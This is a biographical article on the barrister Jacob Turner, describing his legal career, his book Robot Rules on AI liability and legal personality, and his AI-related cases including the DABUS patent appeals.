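# Jacob Turner: barrister and writer on artificial intelligence law

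## Legal training and early career, 2007 to 2018

Jacob Turner is an English barrister at Fountain Court Chambers in London and the author of *Robot Rules* (2018), a book on how the law should treat artificial intelligence. According to New Books Network's *Jacob Turner, "Robot Rules"*, two of its main subjects are liability (legal responsibility for harm) and legal personality (the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which companies have and AI systems do not). Lord Hodge, a UK Supreme Court judge, cited the book in a lecture published by the court (UK Supreme Court, 2023). Turner also acted in a UK Supreme Court case on whether an inventor can patent what an AI system devised. Chambers and Partners, a directory that ranks lawyers, reports that his peers regard him as a leading barrister for AI disputes.

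### Solicitors, barristers and the cab-rank rule

Turner trained as a solicitor and then became a barrister. In England, solicitors mostly work in firms, deal with clients directly and prepare cases. Barristers, who are usually self-employed, argue cases in court and advise on difficult points. Solicitors can also argue cases in the higher courts if they take a further qualification to become solicitor-advocates.

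A person becomes a barrister when formally admitted, or called to the Bar, by one of the Inns of Court, four old societies in London. To gain the full right to practise, a new barrister normally also needs pupillage, a period of supervised training that usually lasts a year. Most then look for a permanent place, or tenancy, in chambers, a group of self-employed barristers who share premises and staff. Fountain Court Chambers' *EDI Handbook December 2025* (2025) defines "Chambers" as the members collectively. Chambers are not a firm, and members of the same chambers can appear against each other in the same case.

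Senior barristers may receive the title of King's Counsel (Queen's Counsel until 2022), and those who hold it usually lead the team in a large case. All other barristers are called juniors, whatever their age. Turner is a junior, so he has often worked under a leader in his bigger cases.

Under the cab-rank rule, a barrister must generally accept suitable work, whatever they think of the client or the cause. The rule exists so that unpopular people and governments can find a lawyer, though it has exceptions, such as conflicts of interest. An argument that Turner made in court for a client is therefore poor evidence of what he believes, and his books and articles are better evidence.

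### Oxford, Harvard and the United Nations

Turner studied Jurisprudence, Oxford's undergraduate law degree, at Worcester College from 2007 to 2010 and took a first. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner*, the source for much of his early record, lists several prizes, including one for his first-year examinations in 2008 and another in 2009 for the best marks in his college in contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and administrative law (which governs how public bodies use their powers). In his finals he had the highest mark in the university in administrative law. LexisNexis' *Jacob Turner* lists a BA in 2010 and an MA in 2013. The Fountain Court profile gives only the MA, which Oxford grants its BA graduates after some years without further examination.

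From 2010 to 2011 he studied on a scholarship at Harvard Law School for an LLM, a one-year master's degree in law. While there he published an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* on revising the emergency provisions of Egypt's constitution. It came out in February 2011, the month mass protests drove President Mubarak from office.

Later in 2011 he worked in New York for Israel's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, as an outside legal consultant and as the ambassador's speechwriter. Fountain Court Chambers (2025) mentioned the post, without naming Israel, when it announced his appointment to a panel of lawyers who act for the British government in international law. After returning to England, he took the Legal Practice Course, then the usual vocational course for future solicitors, and passed with distinction in 2012. That year he also taught law as a non-stipendiary lecturer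 at Worcester College and as a visiting tutor at King's College London.

### Cleary Gottlieb and the law of states in court

Turner worked from 2012 to 2017 at Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, an international law firm with a large practice acting for governments, apart from a year at the Supreme Court. In 2014 he qualified as a solicitor and gained the right to argue civil cases in the higher courts. His biography in *A week in the life of a judicial assistant (Part 1)* describes his speciality as international litigation and arbitration, with a focus on sovereign clients (states). In arbitration, the parties submit their dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court, and national courts will usually enforce the tribunal's award.

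Quartz's author's note *Jacob Turner*, which predates the release of *Robot Rules*, names Russia, Argentina, Greece and Iraq as his clients. Much of the work concerned sovereign debt. A Slovak bank and its shareholder had brought an arbitration against Greece over the restructuring of Greek bonds. Argentina was fighting NML Capital, a fund that held its defaulted debt and had persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval vessel, the *ARA Libertad*. Russia held a $3 billion bond on which Ukraine had defaulted, and was also resisting enforcement of awards that former shareholders of the oil company Yukos had won against it. The hard question in most of these disputes was how far a private creditor can pursue a state and its property, and Turner has continued to work on that question since.

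It is difficult to judge how much of this work was his own. Cases on this scale occupy large teams, and the chambers' profile describes his work on all of them as done "as a solicitor-advocate". That cannot be quite right, because Ghana held the *Libertad* from October to December 2012, two years before he qualified. The profile is more specific about a commercial arbitration worth over $100 million, in which he delivered the opening and closing oral submissions himself. If this description is accurate, that is unusual work for a young solicitor.

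The cab-rank rule binds barristers, not solicitors, so a law firm could have turned these clients away. But a junior lawyer in a firm seldom makes that choice, and putting a client's case does not mean sharing its opinions.

### Articles on war and contract

Turner wrote steadily in these years for law journals and sometimes for magazines. In September 2012 he published an article proposing a synthesis between Islamic and Western *jus in bello*, the rules on how armies may fight. His February 2015 piece on the International Criminal Court was titled "War by Other Means".

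Turner's other main subject was contract law. In July 2013 he wrote about *Rainy Sky v Kookmin*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on how judges should read commercial contracts. The court had held that where a clause has two possible meanings, a judge may prefer the one that makes business sense. Turner's title called a return to literal reading an unintended consequence of the decision, presumably because under the ruling a judge who finds only one possible meaning must apply it. He also reviewed a book on the interpretation of commercial contracts, and wrote with colleagues on bank bail-ins and on what happens when a court sends an arbitral award back to a new tribunal. A June 2013 article on criminal law compared South African and English approaches to "common purpose", the doctrine that makes one person answerable for an accomplice's crime.

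In 2018 Turner told The Jewish Chronicle, for its article *When robots go rogue*, that his background was in international law and the laws of warfare, with an emphasis on autonomous weapons. His publications confirm the interest in war, but none mentioned autonomous weapons in its title until August 2017, when *The Spectator* ran his article on regulating "killer robots". He had already turned to AI by then.

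### A year with Lord Mance

From 2015 to 2016 Turner was judicial assistant to Lord Mance, a Supreme Court justice who had specialised in commercial law at the Bar, according to 7KBW's *Lord Mance*. A judicial assistant is a lawyer who helps a senior judge with research and case preparation for a fixed term. UKSC Blog's *UKSC courts new talent* (2015) announced seven such posts for September 2015 to July 2016, open to qualified solicitors as well as barristers. New Law Journal's *Assistants wanted to support Supreme Court justices* (2018) reported that by early 2018 only about 60 people had held the post since the court opened in 2009.

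Turner described the work in two articles for the same blog. Each week he summarised an application for permission to appeal in a "bench memo" of five or six pages, which took him about a day. Panels of three justices then met to decide which applications to accept, and the assistants could sit in. The panels accepted about a third. During hearings he took notes from a desk behind the judges and looked up points of fact or law. He also discussed the cases with Lord Mance, who challenged him as he would have challenged an experienced barrister making the same argument. Turner found this both daunting and good practice for appearing before a judge.

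Turner (2016) writes in *A week in the life of a judicial assistant (Part 2)* that assistants also discussed judgments while the justices were still writing them, and that they drafted speeches. The speeches he drafted covered subjects from international arbitration to how the law should regulate AI.

Of the cases his chambers list from that year, *Cavendish v Makdessi* is the closest to his writing on contract. Mr Makdessi had agreed to sell Cavendish a controlling stake in the holding company of the Middle East's largest advertising group, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). The contract forbade him to compete with the business afterwards. Litigation Letter's *Supreme Court curtails doctrine of penalty clauses* explains that if he did, Cavendish could withhold the instalments it still owed him and buy his remaining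 shares at net asset value, which excludes the goodwill of the business. The court heard the appeal together with one over an £85 parking charge.

Both cases concerned the rule that English courts will not enforce a "penalty", a clause that punishes a party for breaking a contract. Since 1915 the courts had mostly asked whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the other side's loss. The justices replaced that test, and a clause is now a penalty only if the burden it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the contract performed, in the wording reported by the law firm CMS. Cavendish had a legitimate interest in protecting the goodwill it was paying for, and the car park's operator had one in keeping spaces free, so the court upheld both clauses. The majority added a strong initial presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining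 power are the best judges of what is legitimate, according to Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015).

Turner can only have played a late part in this. The UK Supreme Court heard *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) in July 2015, before his post began, and gave judgment on 4 November. Any help he gave came while Lord Mance was finishing his separate opinion.

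Turner watched the whole hearing of *Patel v Mirza*. Mr Patel had paid Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never came and the bet was never placed, so Patel wanted his money back. The court had to decide whether he could recover it even though the agreement was illegal. Nine justices sat instead of the usual five, a sign that the court might change the law. In July 2016 all nine found for Patel, though they disagreed about why. Lord Mance was in the minority that preferred narrower reasoning.

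None of this makes Turner an author of the decisions. Marisa Maleck, a former clerk at the US Supreme Court who visited the London court on an exchange, thought that British assistants had a less substantive role than American clerks, who often write the first draft of an opinion. Turner could also compare the two roles, because in 2016 he won a Pegasus Scholarship for an exchange with the US Supreme Court. Garden Court Chambers' *Danielle Manson starts her Pegasus Scholarship placement today* (2023) describes the scheme as building links between common law professions.

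### *Privy Council Practice*

The year also led to a book, *Privy Council Practice* (Mance and Turner, 2017), a short guide to the procedure of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council. Supreme Court justices also sit on the committee, which is the final court of appeal for Britain's overseas territories, the Crown Dependencies such as Jersey, and some Commonwealth countries. It gave 49 judgments in the financial year 2024–2025, against 43 from the Supreme Court, according to *Same Law*, a lecture at Oxford by the Supreme Court justice Lady Rose (2026). Before Mance and Turner's book, the last practitioner's guide to the committee dated from 1937, according to Oxford University Press' *The history and importance of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council* (2018).

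The publisher's description of Mance and Turner presents the book as especially timely because of *Willers v Joyce* (2016), one of the cases on which Turner assisted at the court. Traditionally the committee's rulings did not bind English courts, even when the same judges were applying the same common law. In 1961, for example, the committee held that a negligent person is liable only for damage of a foreseeable kind, rejecting the wider view that the English Court of Appeal had taken in 1921. In 1964 the Court of Appeal had to choose between its own precedent and the committee's non-binding ruling, and it followed the committee. In *Willers v Joyce*, the Supreme Court held that the committee can expressly direct English courts to treat its decision as English law.

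David Pannick QC, reviewing Mance and Turner in *The Times*, called the book "a stimulating study of a unique institution". Lady Rose relied on it twice in her lecture, more than eight years after publication, which is better evidence of its usefulness. One of those citations is for a practical point about precedent, that a ruling on one territory's law applies in another only where the underlying law is the same.

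### From law firm to chambers

Turner was called to the Bar in 2016 but stayed at Cleary Gottlieb into 2017. Call by itself gives only the title of barrister, so he could go on working as a solicitor, having already qualified as one. The publisher's entry for *Privy Council Practice* describes him as both a barrister and an associate of the firm.

Turner still had to complete pupillage before he could practise independently. His chambers' profile mentions that as a pupil he assisted on an insurance dispute about a major air disaster and on an investor's claim that a state had expropriated its stake in an oil and gas company. He joined Fountain Court Chambers in October 2018, the year *Robot Rules* appeared.

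## How he came to AI law and wrote Robot Rules

Turner's book on AI grew out of a ten-minute speech. Turner (2019), in *Robot Rules*, traces the idea to his year as Lord Mance's judicial assistant, when the judge had to address a conference on the "Future of Law". They chose the regulation of AI as the topic, and Turner helped to prepare the lecture. He told The Jewish Chronicle that his research turned up very little on AI, although he expected it to affect everyone. The newspaper dates the request for the speech to 2015, while the book's acknowledgements date the lecture to 2016. Both dates can be right, since his post spanned both years.

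Some work on AI and law already existed. In his chapter on legal personality, Turner cites an article from 1983 and Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" from 1992. But few people outside universities had read such work, and Turner wanted a general audience.

He spent about two years on the book while working at Cleary Gottlieb and then training as a barrister. He tried out his ideas on students and researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Queen's University in Canada, and he thanks the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, for discussions of AI policy. Palgrave Macmillan published the e-book in October 2018 and the paperback in November, with 2019 as the copyright date. According to a notice at the front, he wrote it in a personal capacity.

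### Killer robots

While he was writing the book, Turner took a public position on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 20 August 2017, 116 AI and robotics specialists, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, signed an open letter urging the United Nations to ban these weapons. Varghese (2017) reported in *Bots on the ground* that the signatories feared a new arms race.

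A week later, in *We should regulate, not ban killer robots*, Turner called their aims laudable but wrote that a ban had about as much chance of success as King Canute had against the tide. China, Russia and the United States were already developing such weapons, he wrote, and none would want to lose an advantage to the others. He also thought banning a single use of AI was increasingly difficult, because the same system can serve many purposes. IBM's Watson, for example, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and by 2012 medical companies had bought it to help diagnose patients.

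The argument about military advantage is awkward for Turner's own position. A state that rejects a ban for fear of falling behind has the same reason to reject any rule strict enough to constrain it. The same problem arises in *Robot Rules*, where he wants rivals to agree on worldwide rules.

### What makes AI different

Turner opens *Robot Rules* with the murder scene from Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment* and asks the reader to imagine that the killer is a robot. The best-known rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from harming a human. Turner points out that Asimov wrote them for fiction and kept them ambiguous so that things could go wrong in his stories. The laws do not settle what a robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders, and they would allow an owner to order a robot to steal.

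Turner then looks for a definition of AI, because people can only obey a rule if they can tell what it covers. He rejects the common definition of AI as technology that performs tasks which would otherwise need human intelligence. He argues that this is circular because it leaves "intelligence" unexplained. He also shows how a definition based on human behaviour can go wrong. In 2011 Nevada's law on self-driving cars defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". That definition would have covered headlights that switch on automatically at dusk. The state repealed it two years later. Turner instead defines AI by a system's ability to make decisions based on principles, according to the summary of his first chapter.

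This ability is also why he thinks AI needs new law. Other technologies are essentially fixed once they are made, according to the Law Society Gazette's review. A machine-learning program can teach itself to play better chess, whereas a bicycle cannot redesign itself to go faster. In his second chapter, Turner highlights that AI makes moral choices and can develop independently of its makers. He gave The JC the example of a system that decides which patient in an emergency ward to treat first. It would not get tired and might avoid some human prejudices, but it would have no pity, and many people would object to a machine making that choice at all.

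The legal difficulty concerns agency and causation. A court normally traces harm back to a person who chose to act, and often asks whether that person could have foreseen the result. If an AI system does something that nobody told it to do and nobody could have predicted, there may be no such person. Turner accepted in 2018 that AI still depended heavily on human input, so this part of his argument was partly a forecast.

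New Books Network summarises the problems that follow under three headings. Responsibility covers who is liable when AI causes harm and who owns what it creates, an issue in the patent case Turner later acted in. Rights covers whether AI should have legal protection or legal personality. Ethics covers how AI should make its choices and whether people should keep some decisions for themselves.

### The insurer and the self-driving car

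In his chapter "Responsibility for AI", Turner goes through the existing rules a court might use, including negligence, product liability, contract, insurance and criminal law. He finds difficulties with each, because AI can act independently and in ways people cannot foresee.

Under British legislation passed in 2018, if a car hits a pedestrian while driving itself, the insurer generally pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Turner told The JC that this leaves open whom the insurer can then sue to recover its money. He named the manufacturer, the person in the car and the designer of the AI.

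Each of these claims could fail. The passenger was not driving and may have done nothing wrong. A claim against the manufacturer for a defective product usually depends on how safe the car was when it was supplied, which is hard to judge if the software has changed since. The designer is liable in negligence only for a kind of harm that a reasonable designer would have foreseen. If all three claims fail, the insurer bears the loss and recovers it through higher premiums. The insurer has paid the victim either way, so the gap in the law matters less here than it would where nobody has to insure.

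Giving the car legal personality would add a fourth possible defendant, but suing it would be pointless unless it had money or insurance of its own. In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament instead required a business to take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle behaves.

### The case for legal personality

Turner separates the question of whether AI deserves rights from whether the law should treat it as a person. His chapter on rights compares robots with animals, whose legal protection has grown over time, and considers four arguments for giving robots rights. The first is that a robot might one day be able to feel pain. The others concern human compassion, the value of AI to humanity, and the way the line between people and machines blurs as people add technology to their bodies. Palgrave Macmillan's 2018 press release for *Robot Rules* describes the question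 as whether some AI systems might one day receive protections similar to those of animals.

In his summary of the chapter on legal personality, Turner describes it as a fiction, a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can grant when doing so is useful. Companies have it although they feel nothing. An AI system with legal personality could have a much smaller bundle than a human being has, such as the capacity to own assets and to be sued.

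Turner gives pragmatic and moral grounds for granting AI legal personality. The main pragmatic ground is that an AI system could itself be liable when no person was. He also considers whether legal personality would encourage innovation, provide an owner for works that AI creates, and give a system something of its own to lose. The moral ground applies only if AI turns out to deserve rights, which legal personality could then help protect. He concludes that legal personality is a possible "elegant solution" to these problems, rather than something the law must adopt at once.

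Turner also discusses ways AI might get legal personality without a worldwide decision to grant it. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in some US states a person could set up a company, place an AI system in control and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work. A second route is recognition across borders. In a 1991 case that Turner cites, the English Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple to claim a stolen statue because the temple was a legal person in India. If one country made AI systems legal persons, courts elsewhere might have to decide whether to recognise them.

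Even if the principle is sound, it faces practical obstacles. A company has an entry in a public register, but software can run as thousands of copies that change in different ways, and it is unclear which of them would be the "person". Turner therefore thinks a way to identify or register the software would help any such scheme.

### Would it protect the people behind the system?

The most serious objection to giving AI systems legal personality is that companies would use them to avoid paying for harm. A business could transfer a risky system to a new legal person with almost no assets. If the system injured someone, the victim would have a claim against the system but nothing to collect, and the business would keep its profits. Turner calls this the "Robots as Liability Shields" objection.

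One of its leading proponents is Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher whom Turner describes as a vocal critic of legal personality for AI. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), Bryson and her co-authors, like Turner, regard legal personhood as a fiction that legislators could extend to robots, but they think doing so would be a mistake. One precedent Turner cites in this part of the chapter is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that collapsed in 1985 with large debts. Its creditors sued the member states, and the English courts held that the states did not have to pay.

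Turner's answer relies on company law. Limited companies also shield their owners, and he quotes Lord Sumption's remark in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) that their separate personality is economically as well as legally fundamental. This implies that societies already accept some shielding in return for the benefits of companies. He cites the same case on the courts' power to look behind a company when its owner abuses it. Courts could presumably also use that power against the owner of an AI system.

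That is a good reply to the claim that legal personality always defeats accountability, but it is weaker as a practical safeguard. In *Prest*, Lord Sumption confined the power to cases where someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation. A business that transferred a risky system to a separate legal person before any accident would not normally be doing that, so the victim would still go unpaid. Money set aside in advance would help more. Turner seems to have had something like this in mind, since his discussion of a system's possible duties refers to international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Lord Sales (2019), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, suggested that legislators could combine legal personality with compulsory insurance and vicarious liability, under which one person answers for the acts of another.

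No such scheme exists in English law. In July 2025 the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI. It described legal personality as a radical option for cases where no existing person would be liable. The Commission made no recommendation. It thought that current systems were probably not advanced enough to justify legal personality, but that the rapid development of AI made the option worth discussing.

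Others reject the comparison with companies altogether. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) attacks it on political grounds, arguing that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability, and that technology investors now want to extend the fiction to robots. For readers who already think companies protect their owners too well, Turner's analogy is a reason against legal personality for AI. Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, suggests that superintelligence might force lawyers to rethink the law itself, and that legal personality might then depend less on how sophisticated machines are than on whether humanity can preserve its moral and institutional sovereignty.

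### Who should write the rules

Turner argues that societies must design the institutions that will write the rules for AI before deciding what the rules should be, since people are more likely to accept rules from a body they regard as legitimate. He thinks companies should not write the rules alone, because they have an interest in the result. He does not want to leave the task to judges either, because a judge decides only the dispute that the parties bring, usually after the harm has happened, whereas a legislature can consult widely and act in advance. He also wants general principles that apply across industries, because he expects AI systems to become less specialised.

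The later chapters contain more specific proposals for these institutions to consider. For the people who build AI, Turner discusses professional licences, auditors and an equivalent of the Hippocratic oath. He also considers a kind of driving licence for members of the public who use AI. For the systems themselves, he looks at rules that would require AI to identify itself and explain its decisions, rules against bias, and a "kill switch" to shut a system down.

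Turner wants the basic principles to be international. If every country made its own, businesses would have to pay to comply with them all, and some could move to wherever the rules were weakest. He told The JC that separate national rules, or none, would bring back "the curse of Babel". In the biblical story, God stops people from building a tower to heaven by giving them different languages. Turner's reading is that they lose their common purpose even though they still have their tools.

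One of Turner's models for a global code is the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed during the space race. It set out broad principles and left the details for later. Michael Cross, who reviewed the book for the Law Society Gazette, doubted the comparison, because both governments had their own reasons for presenting space exploration as peaceful while they carried on secret research in breach of the treaty. Turner's own argument in the *Spectator*, that the great powers would not give up a military advantage in AI, supports the same doubt. He answers in part that states can join a global code out of self-interest. He also proposes model laws that countries can adapt, and would leave some decisions to national regulators. Cross thought Turner's proposal for an international academy, which would train people in AI law and spread expertise, was more realistic.

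### Reviews and judicial citations

Lord Neuberger, a former President of the Supreme Court, wrote the foreword. He called the book "timely, thought-provoking and significant" and saw "real logical attraction" in legal personality for AI. He observed that a company can act only through human beings, while AI will be able to act on its own initiative. He added that this also makes the idea more unsettling in the case of AI. Forewords are invited, so this is not an independent review, but he gives his own reasons as well as praise.

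Cross's review is better evidence that the book could persuade people. He began the book "instinctively hostile" to the idea that AI needed a new body of regulation, and nearly 400 pages later he had changed his mind. The publisher's page for *Robot Rules* quotes further praise, including a recommendation in the *Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review* that every legislator own a copy. But publishers choose such extracts, and one credited to the website Phys.org repeats the wording of Palgrave Macmillan's press release. Detailed academic criticism of the book is harder to find.

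Two Supreme Court justices have cited Turner in lectures, which do not have the legal force of judgments. Lord Hodge (2019), in *Law and technological change*, quoted his description of AI as "unlike any other technology or phenomenon that we have had to regulate previously". Turner said this in a podcast interview about *Robot Rules*, and UK Human Rights Blog announced the interview in *Law Pod UK new episode*. Lord Hodge also cited a page of the book as an example of defining AI by tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. He then proposed a broader definition that includes tasks beyond human intelligence. He repeated both citations in *Technology and the Law* (2020) and *The Law and AI* (2023).

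The citation for the definition is strange, because Turner had criticised that approach as circular a few pages earlier. Lord Hodge did not cite Turner for legal personality, although he raised the idea in all three lectures. In an earlier lecture, in March 2019, Lord Hodge had gone further and seen "no reason in principle" why the law could not give personality to computers, according to Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests*. He too used the example of the ruined temple.

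Lord Sales engaged more closely with the argument. He cited three pages of the book, but for the name of the liability-shield objection, not for Turner's reply to it. The lectures show that senior judges knew the book and found it a useful reference on AI, but they don't show that either judge had adopted its proposals.

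## Cases and advice for clients at Fountain Court Chambers

Turner's profile at Fountain Court Chambers lists work in commercial fraud, banking, aviation, sanctions and arbitration, and most of the cases on it do not involve AI. In 2021, for example, he appeared alone for Air India in the Court of Appeal and won a case about which journeys fall under the rules on compensation for airline passengers.

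He still acts for states and their institutions. He represents Argentina, which is resisting the enforcement in England of a US$16 billion New York judgment over its failure to make an offer to shareholders when it renationalised an oil company in 2012. He also represents India against a claim by Mehul Choksi, a businessman facing fraud charges there, who alleges that India arranged his kidnapping in Antigua. India denies involvement and claims state immunity, which generally protects a state from being sued in another state's courts. When two rival boards of the Central Bank of Venezuela each claimed control of nearly US$2 billion in reserves at the Bank of England, Turner acted for the board aligned with President Maduro. King's Counsel led him in all three cases, according to Fountain Court Chambers.

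Legal directories, which rely heavily on the opinions of clients and peers, rank Turner as a "Global Market Leader" for AI. Within the UK, they place him in the second band for information technology and sanctions, and in the third for aviation and data protection.

### Thaler and the AI inventor

Turner's best documented AI case began in October 2018, when Dr Stephen Thaler applied for a UK patent on a food and drink container. Three weeks later Thaler applied for another, on a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. He attributed both inventions to DABUS, an AI system he owned, rather than to himself. He and his collaborators filed parallel applications around the world as test cases.

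In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that the right to a patent under the Patents Act 1977 belongs first to the inventor, whom the Act defines as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Anyone else can receive the patent only by claiming through the inventor. An employer, for example, usually owns what its staff invent in the course of their normal duties. An applicant must also file a statement naming the person he believes to be the inventor and, if that is not himself, indicating how he acquired the right to the patent. If he does not do this in time, the Act treats his application as withdrawn.

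Thaler's statements named DABUS as the inventor and based his right to the patents on owning it. In December 2019 a hearing officer at the Intellectual Property Office rejected the statements because DABUS was not a person. The High Court upheld that decision in 2020, and the Court of Appeal did so in 2021 by two judges to one. The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Birss, agreed that a machine could not be an inventor, but he thought Thaler had met the requirement by honestly stating who he believed had devised the inventions. In his view the office had no power to treat the applications as withdrawn merely because that belief was wrong in law.

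Turner appeared in the Supreme Court in March 2023 with Robert Jehan, the patent attorney who had handled the applications from early on, and Ryan Abbott, a law professor. The judgment lists Turner third and attributes the arguments for Thaler to Jehan and Abbott, so the extent of Turner's contribution is unclear.

Their main difficulty was to explain how an invention could pass from a machine to its owner. They relied on accession, a doctrine under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. On this argument, Thaler owned the inventions because he owned DABUS. They added that the Act treats an invention as a kind of property, since it provides that some inventions "belong" to an employer. They also argued that an applicant did not have to name a human inventor at all.

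In December 2023 all five justices rejected the appeal. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, held that an inventor under the Act must be a natural person, meaning a human being, so there was no inventor through whom Thaler could claim. Thaler could not claim by accession either, because it applies when one physical thing produces another, and an idea for a new container is not a physical thing. The office had been entitled to treat the applications as withdrawn because Thaler had named no person as inventor and shown no valid right of his own.

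The court did not decide whether inventions made by AI ought to be patentable, or whether Parliament should widen the meaning of "inventor". It also did not find that DABUS had invented anything. The office had accepted Thaler's account of the facts, and nobody had investigated it. Lord Kitchin said the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

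The case did not test the argument for legal personality in Turner's book, because Thaler never suggested that DABUS was a legal person. Legal personality would not have helped him anyway, since the Act requires an inventor to be a human being, which rules out even companies. Lord Hodge, one of the five justices, had been open to legal personality for computers in his lectures. He could agree with the judgment without changing his mind, because the court was only interpreting an existing statute.

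Turner's chambers describe the appeal as the first in which any supreme court considered the legal issues arising from AI. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as AI and as a supreme court, since the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in 2016 on a judge's use of an algorithmic risk score in sentencing.

### Thaler names himself

Two days after he lost, Thaler filed a new form naming himself as the inventor in a later application for the same inventions. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived them autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The office refused this application too, in August 2024, and he appealed to the High Court.

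Fountain Court's profile describes Turner as sole counsel in this litigation. That may have been true at some stage, but the High Court of England and Wales' *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) lists both Turner and Abbott as counsel for the appeal in July 2025. Turner addressed whether the application was in time, and Abbott addressed whether Thaler could call himself the inventor.

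The timing mattered because the new application was a "divisional", split off from an earlier "parent" application to keep the parent's filing date. Without that date, it would probably fail for lack of novelty, because the parent had already made the inventions public. An applicant can file a divisional only while the parent is still pending. The deadline for naming an inventor on Thaler's parent application passed on 16 June 2021. He filed the divisional on 10 May 2022, and the office ruled against the parent two weeks later. The divisional was therefore in time only if the parent lapsed when the office ruled, rather than at the deadline.

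Turner argued for the later date. The judge, Michael Tappin KC, asked him whether an application would also survive past the deadline if the applicant had filed no statement at all. Turner replied that a decision was needed only when the failure was disputed, not when it was clear. The judge thought this showed that the argument was weak, because people could disagree about which failures were clear. He also pointed out that an applicant could then extend the deadline just by demanding a hearing.

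Thaler's side also relied on human rights law, which protects people's possessions. They argued that a patent application is property, so the court should read the Act in a way that avoided taking it from him. The judge answered that this kind of property had always been conditional on meeting the Act's requirements, so Thaler lost nothing he had been entitled to keep. During the hearing, Turner abandoned another argument, that the office had led Thaler to believe the parent application was still pending.

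Abbott had more support from abroad. Germany's Federal Supreme Court had accepted a form that named Thaler as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. A Swiss court had held that he was an inventor because he had trained DABUS and recognised its output as an invention. But Tappin held that the new form was "obviously defective", since the attached statement identified DABUS, not Thaler, as the deviser. He dismissed the appeal on 1 September 2025 without deciding how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention to count as its inventor.

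Thaler complained that he was worse off for being open. The judge accepted that the office would not have objected if an applicant had named himself and not mentioned the AI. This is a weakness in the present law, because it gives people who use AI to invent things a reason to conceal it. The judge suggested that a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might deserve consideration, but that was not a matter for him.

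Thaler then changed lawyers. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales refused him permission to appeal, and the judge called his grounds of appeal "lengthy and in places incoherent or misconceived". The firm Keystone Law made the written submissions for him, so this criticism does not concern Turner's work. Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

### An investigation into alleged bias

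Turner's other AI clients have included a company accused of using a biased algorithm, banks facing evidence generated by AI, and, according to some biographies, drivers dismissed by software. Because barristers are bound by the cab-rank rule, these cases don't show which side he would have chosen.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the company from 2022 to 2023. Turner's chambers describe the company as the first AI company that the ICO investigated for alleged algorithmic bias. A system can be biased if, for example, it learns from past decisions that treated one group worse than another and repeats the pattern. Data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly, so the ICO has a reason to look at such systems even though it is not an equality regulator.

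The ICO decided to take no enforcement action and to publish nothing. In a biography he supplied to Chambers and Partners, Turner describes this as a successful defence, which he conducted as sole counsel. The result was good for the client, but his side's account is the only one available, and it does not identify the company or describe the system. The ICO may have found no bias, or found a problem that the company agreed to fix, so other companies cannot learn from the case what the regulator expects.

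### AI as evidence against the banks

Nine defendant banks jointly instructed Turner in *Allianz v Deutsche Bank*. The investors suing them sought billions of dollars in damages, alleging that a cartel had manipulated the foreign exchange market between 2003 and 2013. It was a "follow-on" claim, which relies on a regulator's finding, in this case the European Commission's, that companies broke competition law.

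A finding of this kind saves claimants from having to prove misconduct again, but only the misconduct it covers. The decisions the Commission announced in 2019 covered conduct from 2007 onwards, so the investors needed other evidence for the earlier years. They proposed to use AI to generate instances of alleged wrongdoing. Turner's chambers believe these were the first claimants in the world to try to plead and prove their case this way.

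A model can search ten years of currency trading and traders' messages, which no team of lawyers could read line by line. But a defendant must know what it is accused of and be able to answer it. A bank can question a witness who alleges that two traders fixed a price on a certain morning, and it can look at the messages. If a model picked out that morning because it resembles other suspicious ones, the bank will want to know what data the model used and how often it is wrong. A judge would also have to decide whether an unusual pattern is evidence of collusion or only a reason to look for evidence.

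The case settled, according to Turner's biography in the directory, so it produced no final ruling on these questions.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, went to court in Amsterdam over software that they said had fined them or ended their contracts. European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing one's work is clearly serious enough. The harder question was whether a decision is still based "solely" on automated processing when an employee looks at the computer's recommendation before acting on it.

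In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. It found that human involvement in several of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic. This matters because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by paying someone to approve whatever the software recommended.

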